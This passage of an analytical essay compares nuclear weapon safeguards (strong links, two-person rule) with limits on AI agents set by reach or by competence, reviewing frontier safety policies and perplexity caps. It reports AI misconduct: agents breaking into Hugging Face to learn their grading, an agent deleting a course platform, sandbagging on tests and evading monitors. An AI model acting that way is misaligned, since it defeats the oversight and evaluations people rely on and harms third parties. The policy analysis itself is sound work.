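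There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible patterns. All would be equally safe if accidents produced A and B like tosses of a fair coin, but accidents are often regular. Spray and Cooper consider a pattern of 23 A's followed by one B. A fair coin would produce it once in 16.8 million tries, but a fault that produced A 23 times out of 24 would produce it about once in 64.

A pattern with equal numbers of A's and B's guards against accidents that favour one type of event, because any such bias makes the whole pattern less likely. But equal numbers still allow ABABAB, which a live wire could produce by swinging between two others. Designers therefore also balance the pairs, so that A follows A about as often as B does. For the balanced pattern that Spray and Cooper use as an example, their formula gives a worst-case chance of about one in eight million that an accident produces it, if each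 event in the accident depends at most on the one before. They allow for hidden weaknesses that might make a pattern 100 to 1,000 times less safe. Even at 1,000 times, the chance would be about one in 8,000.

Some strong links accept a reset signal and allow another attempt, which lets a crew reverse its decision. Repeated attempts could also give an electrical fault more chances to produce the correct pattern by accident. The designers assumed that a fault might continue for 30 days, so these links need a longer pattern. One model uses a pattern of 47 events.

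Some aircraft crews enter the 47-event signal with eight keystrokes on a keyboard. Each keystroke gives the length of a run of identical events, and equipment nearer the weapon expands the eight numbers into the full pattern. Spray and Cooper reject this method because an accident would need to produce only eight correct inputs. Their formula puts the worst-case probability at one in four. The equipment would also filter out many wrong patterns that would otherwise lock the switch. Using one keystroke for each event would avoid these problems, but they think crews could not do this reliably.

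The proposed alternative is to keep the pattern on a separate object, such as a plug, a card or a bar code, which the crew inserts into a reader only when it intends to use the weapon. The aircraft's equipment then passes on one event at a time and never stores the whole pattern. Until the crew inserts the object, no fault in the aircraft can release the signal from memory, because the signal is not stored there.

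### One in a million

American designers aim to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation below one in a billion in normal conditions and one in a million in abnormal ones, such as a crash or fire. The first figure usually applies to a weapon's lifetime and the second to a single accident. The National Security Archive describes the standard on a different basis, as a risk of no more than one in a million a year for an arsenal of at least ten thousand weapons. For 10,000 weapons, that averages one in ten billion per weapon each year.

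No test could show directly that a weapon meets the one-in-a-million goal, because it would take millions of crashes. Designers instead aim for each strong link and its associated parts to fail no more than once in a thousand accidents. Two of them then give:

*1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000*

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, which means that the failure of one link makes the failure of the other no more likely. Suppose instead that a fraction *s* of each link's failures come from something that defeats both, such as a fire hotter than either can withstand. If each link fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is:

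*sp + ((1 − s)p)²*

The table uses invented values of *s*, with *p* at one in a thousand.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both links fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |

If one failure in ten has a common cause, the chance that both links fail is about 100 times higher than the product of their separate failure rates. Adding a third link that the same cause could defeat would barely help, because the chance that all three fail would still be about one in 10,000.

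The historical record is not enough to determine how independent the links are. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. But if each accident had a 5% chance of causing one, there would still be about a one in five chance of seeing none in 32 accidents. Some of the early bombs also had their nuclear material stored separately, so they could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

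In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts found they could not calculate how unsafe the older weapons were in some accidents. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials nevertheless decided that more studies and gradual improvement were acceptable because no accidental detonation had happened. The experts objected and named four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979.

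### Two people and no exceptions

Strong links offer little protection against a person who is authorized to handle a weapon and decides to misuse it. The *two-person rule* deals with this by requiring at least two authorized people for any critical action.

Two officers run each launch centre for Minuteman missiles. When an order arrives, they compare its code with one in a sealed envelope, which they keep in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one lock and holds only one of the two launch keys. The keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both. The officers must turn their keys together, and a crew in another launch centre must check the order and turn its keys too.

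Air Force rules require both people on a two-person team to know the task and to be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. A guard who could not tell a routine test from an arming procedure would not count as the second person, even if present throughout.

The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program determines who may do this work. Commanders review candidates' medical and personnel records, background investigations, technical skill and judgement before certifying them. Supervisors and colleagues must then report problems such as heavy drinking, serious debt or emotional distress, and a commander can suspend someone at once.

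The military therefore checks both competence and trustworthiness, but it gives no one sole control of the weapon, however well they do on either. Even an officer with twenty years of perfect service cannot open both locks on the safe. Vetting makes a dangerous act less likely, but it cannot rule out a sudden breakdown or a well-hidden motive. The two-person rule limits the harm from such a failure, which could otherwise kill millions of people.

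The rule does not limit the president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Launch crews check that an order is genuine, but not whether it is wise or whether the president is sane. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked, during missile training in the 1970s, how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

This arrangement partly reflects a wish to take power away from the military. Knight-Boyle notes that the order to drop the first atomic bombs cited the approval of the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff. She argues that President Truman's exclusion from much of the planning probably influenced his decision to take control of the use of nuclear weapons in August 1945. Kennedy said in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have the decision, and that "History had given him this power."

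The two-person rule protects against people who act without a valid order, but it has no effect when a president validly orders a reckless launch. The weaknesses that justify pairing launch officers, such as illness, drink and stress, also affect presidents. Knight-Boyle cites Nixon's heavy drinking and Kennedy's use of strong painkillers. In a 2023 poll, 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch. Supporters of sole authority can argue that a second vote might delay or block retaliation during an attack, when a president may have only minutes to decide.

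### When extra safeguards fail together

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that adding safeguards can make a system less safe. He makes this case in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near misses in the American nuclear force, and in a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. One of his reasons is that safeguards can share a cause of failure, as they did at Goldsboro. Another is that each addition makes a system more complicated, so operators find it harder to understand and its parts can interact in ways nobody planned.

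The crash at Thule, in Greenland, illustrates the problem of complexity, because a backup for detecting an attack could have created a convincing false alarm. The Air Force kept a B-52 flying near the early-warning radar there so the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station. In January 1968, a bomber on this duty crashed about seven miles from the runway with four hydrogen bombs on board. None produced a nuclear explosion. Sagan points out that if one had, headquarters might have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, exactly as it would in a Soviet attack.

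Sagan's other concern is that people work less carefully when they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. Suppose an inspector working alone misses one fault in 100. Two equally careful inspectors, working independently, would together miss only one in 10,000. But if each relaxes because of the other and misses one in ten, together they miss one in 100, the same as one inspector working alone.

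Plummer and Greenwood's account addresses part of Sagan's criticism, though they were not replying to him. Sandia's engineers were already trying to prevent common-cause failures in their hardware. Designers use two different kinds of strong link, so that one weakness is less likely to defeat both. Each link also requires a different signal, because a single wrong connection could otherwise open both. A safety group with separate funding and management reviews each design. The exclusion region also reduces complexity, since fewer parts have to work correctly for the weapon to stay safe.

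Plummer and Greenwood concede that the links are not always fully independent. Ideally, each strong link would have its own weak link and its own way of passing energy, but a weapon may not have enough room or suitable parts. The oldest weapons still in service when they wrote had no strong links with unique signals.

The engineers' answer is convincing for hardware, because they can burn, crush and electrify a strong link to see how it fails. It is much weaker for people, because two launch officers have the same training and commanders and may have spent months on duty together, and no laboratory test can measure how likely one is to go along with the other's mistake.

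## The case for limits set by reach

Launch officers never have sole control of a missile, however good their records, because one missile can kill so many people. Advocates of limiting AI systems by reach reason similarly. An administrator can list an agent's credentials, tools and network connections today and remove any that its task does not need. Removing them protects against mistakes, hostile users and misaligned agents, and nobody has to predict how the agent would behave.

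### Three gaps in competence-based limits

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the fullest case for this position. It focuses on much larger harms than a deleted course platform. Its "loss of control" category starts at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a threshold adapted from a US government risk assessment, and extends to human extinction. Incidents like the one at DataTalks.Club would fall into a lower category, "deviation", because people can contain them cheaply.

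They write that a framework built on competence and propensity, rather than reach, would be "intuitive and ideal", but that it would be hard for policymakers to use today or would leave too much out. They give three reasons.

One argument for setting limits by reach is that researchers do not agree on which competences matter. Stix and colleagues compared the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI with the International AI Safety Report, both of which drew on a wide range of experts. Both documents list deception, self-replication, skill at AI research and a system's awareness of its own situation. The report adds persuasion, hacking and several others. The code adds propensities, such as seeking power.

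Researchers also disagree about what each competence involves. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" is roughly the ability to spread, obtain resources and keep running without human help. Some researchers think this is dangerous only if a system can copy itself, and others do not. A tester has to settle that question before deciding what to test.

The third gap is in the thresholds. Anthropic set its first threshold for AI research at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Google DeepMind set one at a substantial acceleration of AI progress. Neither company stated how likely people would be to lose control at its threshold. Separate thresholds are also of little use for judging combinations of abilities, such as moderate skill at both hacking and persuasion.

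These gaps are a serious problem for anyone who wants to restrict systems because of their dangerous skills, but they matter less for ordinary reliability testing. A firm can measure how often an agent pays the wrong supplier without any theory of how people might lose control of AI.

### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues propose that organisations look instead at three things outside the model: its deployment context, its affordances and its permissions.

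The *deployment context* is the environment together with the use. An AI system that transliterates archived military documents and one that helps select targets both work for the armed forces, but only the second is in a "high-stakes" context. A malfunction there would probably cause severe harm, and complexity and lack of time would make it likely to spread. It need not be more likely to occur than elsewhere. Stix and colleagues suggest that critical infrastructure, the military and AI research are high-stakes environments. They advise organisations to work out how a failure could pass through connected systems, and to reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

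For each affordance, the organisation should ask whether the task needs it, list every action it would make possible, and use permissions to rule out the dangerous ones. It should grant only the permissions that the task requires, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. It should also consider how much human oversight each permission removes. An agent allowed to run any code on a machine, for example, can act without its user knowing. Another risk to consider is whether an advanced system could persuade a poorly informed user to give it more access. The organisation should repeat the review at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

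Stix and colleagues apply this to an assistant that summarises and answers one person's email. Its developers propose to give it access to the internet and the user's files and calendar, and permission to read, send and delete messages.

| Proposed access | Concern | Narrower alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | The assistant can answer email without it | Remove it |
| Deleting messages | The user could not get them back | Let the assistant archive them |
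| The user's files | The assistant could attach any file on the device | Share one folder that only the user can fill, require approval before sending, or have the user attach files by hand |
| The whole inbox | The assistant could leak one person's messages to another | Show it only the current conversation |

None of these changes requires testing the model. The assistant can still reach the outside world by sending email, and the example does not consider attackers who hide instructions in incoming messages. But an assistant that can see only one conversation and one folder can leak far less than one with access to the whole inbox and every file.

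The framework still requires some estimate of the system's skill, because its checklist includes the questions of what behaviour a permission would unlock "given the AI system capabilities" and whether the system could manipulate people into giving it more access.

Deciding which contexts are high-stakes takes judgement too. Stix and colleagues based their list partly on a review of 130 works, which yielded only 12 hypothetical loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough for their cost to be estimated. Two involved critical infrastructure and two involved the military. Official lists of critical sectors support part of the Stix list but differ from one another. The EU's includes space and public administration, for example, while the American list includes dams and the defence industry. A government can settle such differences by law, which it cannot do for disagreements about which skills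 would let an AI system escape control.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position with a different argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that AI will change society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control.

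Narayanan and Kapoor divide "intelligence" into *capability* and *power*, and define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". They say people fear that growing capability will give AI systems more power, and that more power will lead to a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They write that people who worry about superintelligence are pessimistic about keeping capable systems from gaining power, and so concentrate on making powerful systems act in human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent capable systems from acquiring enough power to cause a catastrophe.

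Power in this sense is broader than reach, because two agents with the same password have the same access, but the more skilful one can change more with it. Still, most of the controls in the essay act on access or its effects. They include access controls, reversible changes, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a preset safety limit.

The essay also gives a reason not to rely on the model's own judgement. Suppose an attacker asks a model to write a persuasive email. The model cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or for stealing passwords, because the rest of the plan is in the attacker's software. It could judge better if it had extensive access to the user's personal information, but then an attacker could steal that information through the model. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences in email filters, browsers and operating systems. This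 is a good argument about deliberate misuse, but it applies less well to accidents, where the agent may already have the information it needs, as Claude Code did when it unpacked Grigorev's old state file.

Narayanan and Kapoor support limits on power, but they also treat proven reliability as a reason to grant access. They expect that a system will have to "demonstrate reliable performance in less critical contexts" before anyone gives it access to consequential decisions.

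Narayanan and Kapoor have since defended and extended the argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In May 2026, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they renamed after the essay, they argued against restricting the release of capable models. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, they wrote, and rival states can match the leading models within months. They would rather governments invest in resilience by spreading defences across society. If dangerous skills will spread anyway, protecting the things an attacker could use them on becomes more important.

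In summer 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. The break-in shows the harm that excess access can do, but it also shows the main weakness of limits on reach, since a skilled system may extend its own reach. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) presents its position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

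*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply posted on an online forum, attacks the distinction between capability and power. It argues that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for power. Powerful people may not be the cleverest, but they can hire physicists, and AI systems will be able to hire both people and other AIs. This is a good reason to expect capability to be hard to separate from power. But the distinction is still useful, because a system needs money and a way to contact whoever it hires, and people can restrict both.

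### The nuclear regulators' chart

Nuclear regulators have used the idea of reach to sort proposed uses of AI. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, plots each use on two axes, the significance of a failure and the amount of autonomy.

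| | AI informs or assists people | AI operates with little or no human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region one: the most flexibility | Region two: less time for people to respond to faults |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three: people can check the output before acting on it | Region four: people may be unable to check the output in time |

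A system that helps engineers design safety equipment might fall in region three. A hidden error could do serious harm, so the regulators want a robust process for checking its output. AI-optimised control of a reactor might fall in region four, where either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the damage when it fails. The regulators suggest pairing AI with the simplest technology that can limit the damage. For some uses, they write, the consequences of failure may be so great that an operator would find it very hard to justify using AI at all.

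Neither axis measures competence, but competence could still affect what operators may do. The regulators expect that engineers may one day develop ways to verify that an AI system is reliable enough for high-consequence work. An operator with such evidence might be able to justify a use it could not justify before.

A use can also be more dangerous than it appears from the AI system's direct connections alone. In the regulators' example, a system studies maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The system has no direct connection to the reactor, but with less maintenance, the turbine may shut down unexpectedly more often, which would shut down the reactor and put needless demands on its protection systems.

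The three regulators state that their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that the chart does not show how to quantify risk. Each regulator may still assess a use that another has accepted.

### Human control over nuclear use

Several governments have stated that AI must not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. At a 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

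Section 1638 of the US defence authorization act for fiscal 2025 makes it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It names three safeguards: how weapon systems function, the checking of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action.

Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower statement when they met in Peru in November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty, and it gave neither country a way to check the other's compliance.

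These commitments apply however skilled the AI is, so even a system that had never made an error in testing would not be allowed to decide. But the Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision itself, so either country could still use AI to judge whether an attack was under way. A president with only minutes to respond might have little choice but to trust that judgement. The 2022 commitment covers this case better because it includes the actions that inform a decision.

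### The objection from incentives

Valuable work often needs the access that a limit on reach would withhold. An agent cannot pay suppliers without access to money or repair a power grid without access to the grid. A company that keeps its agents away from live systems may lose business to a rival that does not, and a government may have the same worry about an enemy. Stix and colleagues accept this objection. They expect the pressure to grow as systems improve, because restricting a more capable system prevents more useful work.

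*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues that the most aggressive users will set the speed of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a specialised prediction tool, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this use has mostly bypassed institutions. The group expects the most important users to be AI companies, governments and armed forces, and notes that AI companies face little regulation. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that companies in a race have a reason to accept errors if that lets them move faster. It also argues that AI has already gained access to consequential decisions, citing its wide use in the US armed forces.

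Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main thing keeping people in control of AI, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. They want regulation where market forces fall short, and use self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently. Companies competed to make their feeds more compelling, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to one product.

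The access that companies give their agents is probably more like social media than self-driving cars in this respect. A crash happens in public, but outsiders cannot see what an agent can reach on a company's servers until something goes wrong. The company has good reason to limit that access if it would bear the loss itself, as Grigorev did, but less reason if the loss would fall on others, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, although military competition may create the strongest pressure.

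The objection therefore gives good reason to expect access to widen. But it does not support basing limits on competence instead, because a company that is falling behind its competitors can lower the pass mark on a test as easily as it can grant access.

### The "state of vulnerability"

Stix and colleagues turn the point about incentives into a broader argument about the future:

1. AI systems will keep becoming more capable.
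2. Economic and strategic pressure will give them broader access, including in high-stakes contexts.
3. Society will therefore reach a *state of vulnerability*, in which some system has, or could acquire, enough skill and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something sets it off.
4. Two things could set it off. One is misalignment, when a system's goals differ from what people intended. The other is a "pure malfunction", an error that has nothing to do with its goals.
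5. Even if researchers solve misalignment, nobody can guarantee that a pure malfunction will never happen.
6. A loss of control will therefore happen eventually on most paths, and "every deployment is a roll of the dice".

One example of a pure malfunction comes from OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. When users asked about one rare string of characters, a model explained the word "distribute" instead. Nobody had foreseen the fault, and it is reasonable to expect others like it.

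The first five steps are plausible, but the sixth does not follow from them. A malfunction causes a loss of control only if it is the right kind of malfunction in the right place. A model that defines the wrong word in a power station's help system is unlikely to black out a country. Stix and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining a state of vulnerability as one in which any trigger would be enough. But then broad access does not show that society will reach that state, because backups, circuit breakers and human operators might still stop most failures.

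A risk that never reaches zero also doesn't have to lead to disaster. If the chance of a loss of control stayed at 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63%. But if it started at 1% and fell by a quarter each year as safeguards improved, the chance of one ever happening would be only about 4%. The long-run risk depends on whether safety improves faster than access widens, and Stix and colleagues estimate neither rate. They count the branches of a diagram, which does not show how likely each branch is.

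They also argue that because nobody can prove a system safe, we should assume it will fail, and they cite the precautionary principle in support. That assumption may be sensible for planning, but it is not evidence about what will happen. The record of nuclear accidents is too short to prove the arsenals safe, but it does show that people can keep a dangerous situation stable for decades.

Stix and colleagues allow for this. Their first recommendation is to avoid the state of vulnerability. If society reaches it anyway, they want governments and companies to keep a loss of control in "perennial suspension" through tests before deployment, constant monitoring, limits on what systems can affect, and emergency plans that people can carry out quickly.

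### Buying time and capping losses

Limits on reach can be worth having even if competition eventually removes them all. Suppose again that the yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by a quarter each year, and that this improvement comes from research that doesn't require giving systems dangerous access. Withholding that access for five years would then cut the total risk from about 4% to about 1%. If the yearly risk stayed at 1%, the same delay would only postpone the danger. Delay is most useful when people spend it making systems safer, though some of that work may require experience with real access.

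Limits can also reduce the damage from a failure. An agent that makes payments from an account holding $10,000, with no credit, cannot lose more than that from the account, no matter when it fails. Someone who is certain the agent will fail has the most reason to want this cap. Restricting the email assistant to a single folder limits the damage in the same way.

For some hazards, such as nuclear weapons, the only useful limit is no access at all, because an AI system that could launch even one warhead would be too dangerous. AI research is even harder to limit, because it may produce a more capable system that its developers then deploy elsewhere. The restrictions a company places on a research agent's computers and data do not automatically apply to the models the agent helps to build.

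## The case for limits set by competence

A developer can test each new model for dangerous skills before anyone uses it, even a model that an AI agent helped to build. The largest AI developers do this and base extra safeguards on the results. Companies that deploy agents tend instead to treat skill as a reason to give an agent more freedom.

### How developers set thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies with capability thresholds, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

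OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. A model has High capability if it "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical capability if it "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". OpenAI applies these levels to biology and chemistry, to cybersecurity, and to AI's ability to improve itself.

For each main route to severe harm that it can foresee, Google DeepMind defines the minimum capabilities a model would need, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber attacks, large-scale manipulation and AI research. Version 3.1, from April, added lower "tracked" levels for harms that are significant but less severe.

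Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, DeepMind's staff run tests based on particular threats. They give the model extra software and computing time, because customers or thieves could do the same and get more out of it than a plain test would show. They also set alert thresholds, which should warn them if a model might reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches none of these levels, DeepMind's framework treats its risk as acceptable, whatever customers later connect it to.

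Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) defines its threshold for AI research more exactly than earlier versions, which used an entry-level researcher as the benchmark. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, their combined annual gain is ninefold, and doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain.

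In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Five days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Anthropic crossed the threshold in October, crossed it earlier, or has not yet crossed it.

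### What crossing a threshold triggers

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) bars the company from deploying a model with High capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. The safeguards depend on the skill. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of that version, High capability in biology triggers protection against theft and, for outside release, against misuse, while High capability in self-improvement triggers only protection against theft. OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capability. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber skills in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

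Anthropic's lowest weapons threshold covers models that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. For these models, the company commits to using classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers), allowing exemptions for trusted users, rewarding people who find ways round the defences, and securing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

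Most of these measures control who can use a model, what it will answer and who can steal it, but not how many steps an agent may take before a person approves one. Anthropic comes closest to addressing that question with a threshold for misaligned systems that depends on access as much as on skill. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and some capacity for autonomous action and deception. The company expects it to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors. Its recommendations include dividing up internal systems, reviewing code and restricting what the AI can do.

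The promises behind the thresholds have also weakened. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026 the company has separated what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. When Google DeepMind judges a release, it may also consider whether rivals' equally capable models are already public with few safeguards, in which case its own would add little risk. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the lower levels but faults the company's reliance on internal judgement.

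### Harm that needs no tools

Limits on reach cut a system's connections, which does not help when the danger comes from its answers. A chatbot with no access to the internet or files could still tell someone with the right equipment how to make a nerve agent. Its reach includes the people who read its answers, so removing that reach completely would mean having no users.

Anthropic's higher weapons threshold describes the worst case, in which a team with millions of dollars and recently qualified scientists wants to develop a new chemical or biological weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Such a team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. A model crosses the threshold if it could do the specialist's part of the work from design to deployment.

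The danger grows with the number of users. If one person in ten million wanted to build such a weapon, a model with 100 million users would have ten such people among them. Permissions cannot easily separate them from everyone else, because a vaccine researcher may ask many of the same questions. This is why Anthropic combines classifiers with exemptions for people it trusts.

The strength of this argument depends on what currently stops people from causing the harm. Anthropic assumes in its definition that "scarce human expertise" is the main barrier to new weapons of this kind. Where the barrier is a scarce material, such as the enriched uranium in Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison, guarding the material does more good than restricting an AI's answers. Practical laboratory skill may also be hard to learn from text. In cybersecurity, by contrast, an AI's answer can be almost the whole weapon,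 because attack code is text that can run on an ordinary computer.

The argument shows that limits on reach are not enough for a model with dangerous knowledge, but it gives no reason to relax those limits for an agent that also has tools.

### Testing before deployment

A developer rarely knows what its customers will connect a model to. One firm may use it to draft letters and another to run servers, and anyone who steals the weights can give the model any access they like. Each organisation has to review what an agent can reach in its own deployment, but the developer can test the model's skills before release, and the results apply to every copy. If the developer publishes the weights, these tests may be the last chance to prevent harm, since nobody can recall the copies.

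The tests are better at showing that a model has a skill than that it lacks one, because a model may fail when testers use poor instructions or too little computing time. Google DeepMind acknowledges that others may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it does in its assessments. It makes an exception for AI research because it does not expect anyone to try much harder than Google to draw out this ability, and because it can measure how much AI speeds up its own work.

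A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI says it is still developing tests for this, and Anthropic warns that AI may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a more skilled model. Stix and colleagues also object that experts disagree about which skills to test. For both reasons, a pass is a poor basis for giving a model unlimited access.

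### A cap on competence itself

Thresholds allow skill to keep growing as long as safeguards keep up. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, proposed that developers also agree on limits to skill itself, or "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

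The suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower values are better for both.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that the techniques of modern AI mostly draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. If so, perplexity alone could track progress at every company, even as AI takes over more of the research. He expects new "transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for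 training, but*). He wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that loss reflects only *pretraining*, when a model learns from large amounts of text. It leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which trainers reward a model for results such as solving a science problem or writing working code.

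OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

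Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a company could change its training in ways that worsen the number without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z because it gives Z a probability of zero. Perplexity rises when a model gives a low probability to text that actually occurs, so a single Z in the test text would make this model's perplexity infinite, however capable it was. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from honest changes in method.

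Comparing companies is difficult too. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.2. If one splits the word into two tokens and the other into three, their losses per token are 0.6 and 0.4. This is easily fixed by measuring the loss over the same amount of text. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think a third party could build a shared test fairly easily.

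A cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, judging by the figures in Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, which covers 19 reasoning models with public weights. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose by about 6.9 points a year on a widely used index, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models, especially since a cap would push those companies to work harder on whatever it did not cover.

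Kaplan expects that shift too, and believes reinforcement learning carries more risk of misaligned behaviour. He would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues worry that researchers would keep finding better training methods that went unused while the cap was in force, and that progress could then jump if a company broke the agreement or a thief stole the methods. They still think the cap would help if a reasonable third party ran it, because it would allow more time and set a standard that others could improve.

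That is a fair judgement of perplexity as one part of a plan to slow AI development, but perplexity would be a poor guide to how much freedom a particular agent should have. No proposed cap would have stopped Claude Code from deleting the DataTalks.Club platform, because the caps apply to models much more capable than those of early 2026. They are meant for systems so skilled that people might be unable to monitor them or enforce any limits on their access.

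### Skill as a licence

Most organisations face the more ordinary question of whether to let a useful agent work without interruption. The case for doing so is that capable agents make fewer errors, while each unnecessary human step takes time and can introduce new errors. An agent that stops for 20 approvals and waits 15 minutes for each loses five hours.

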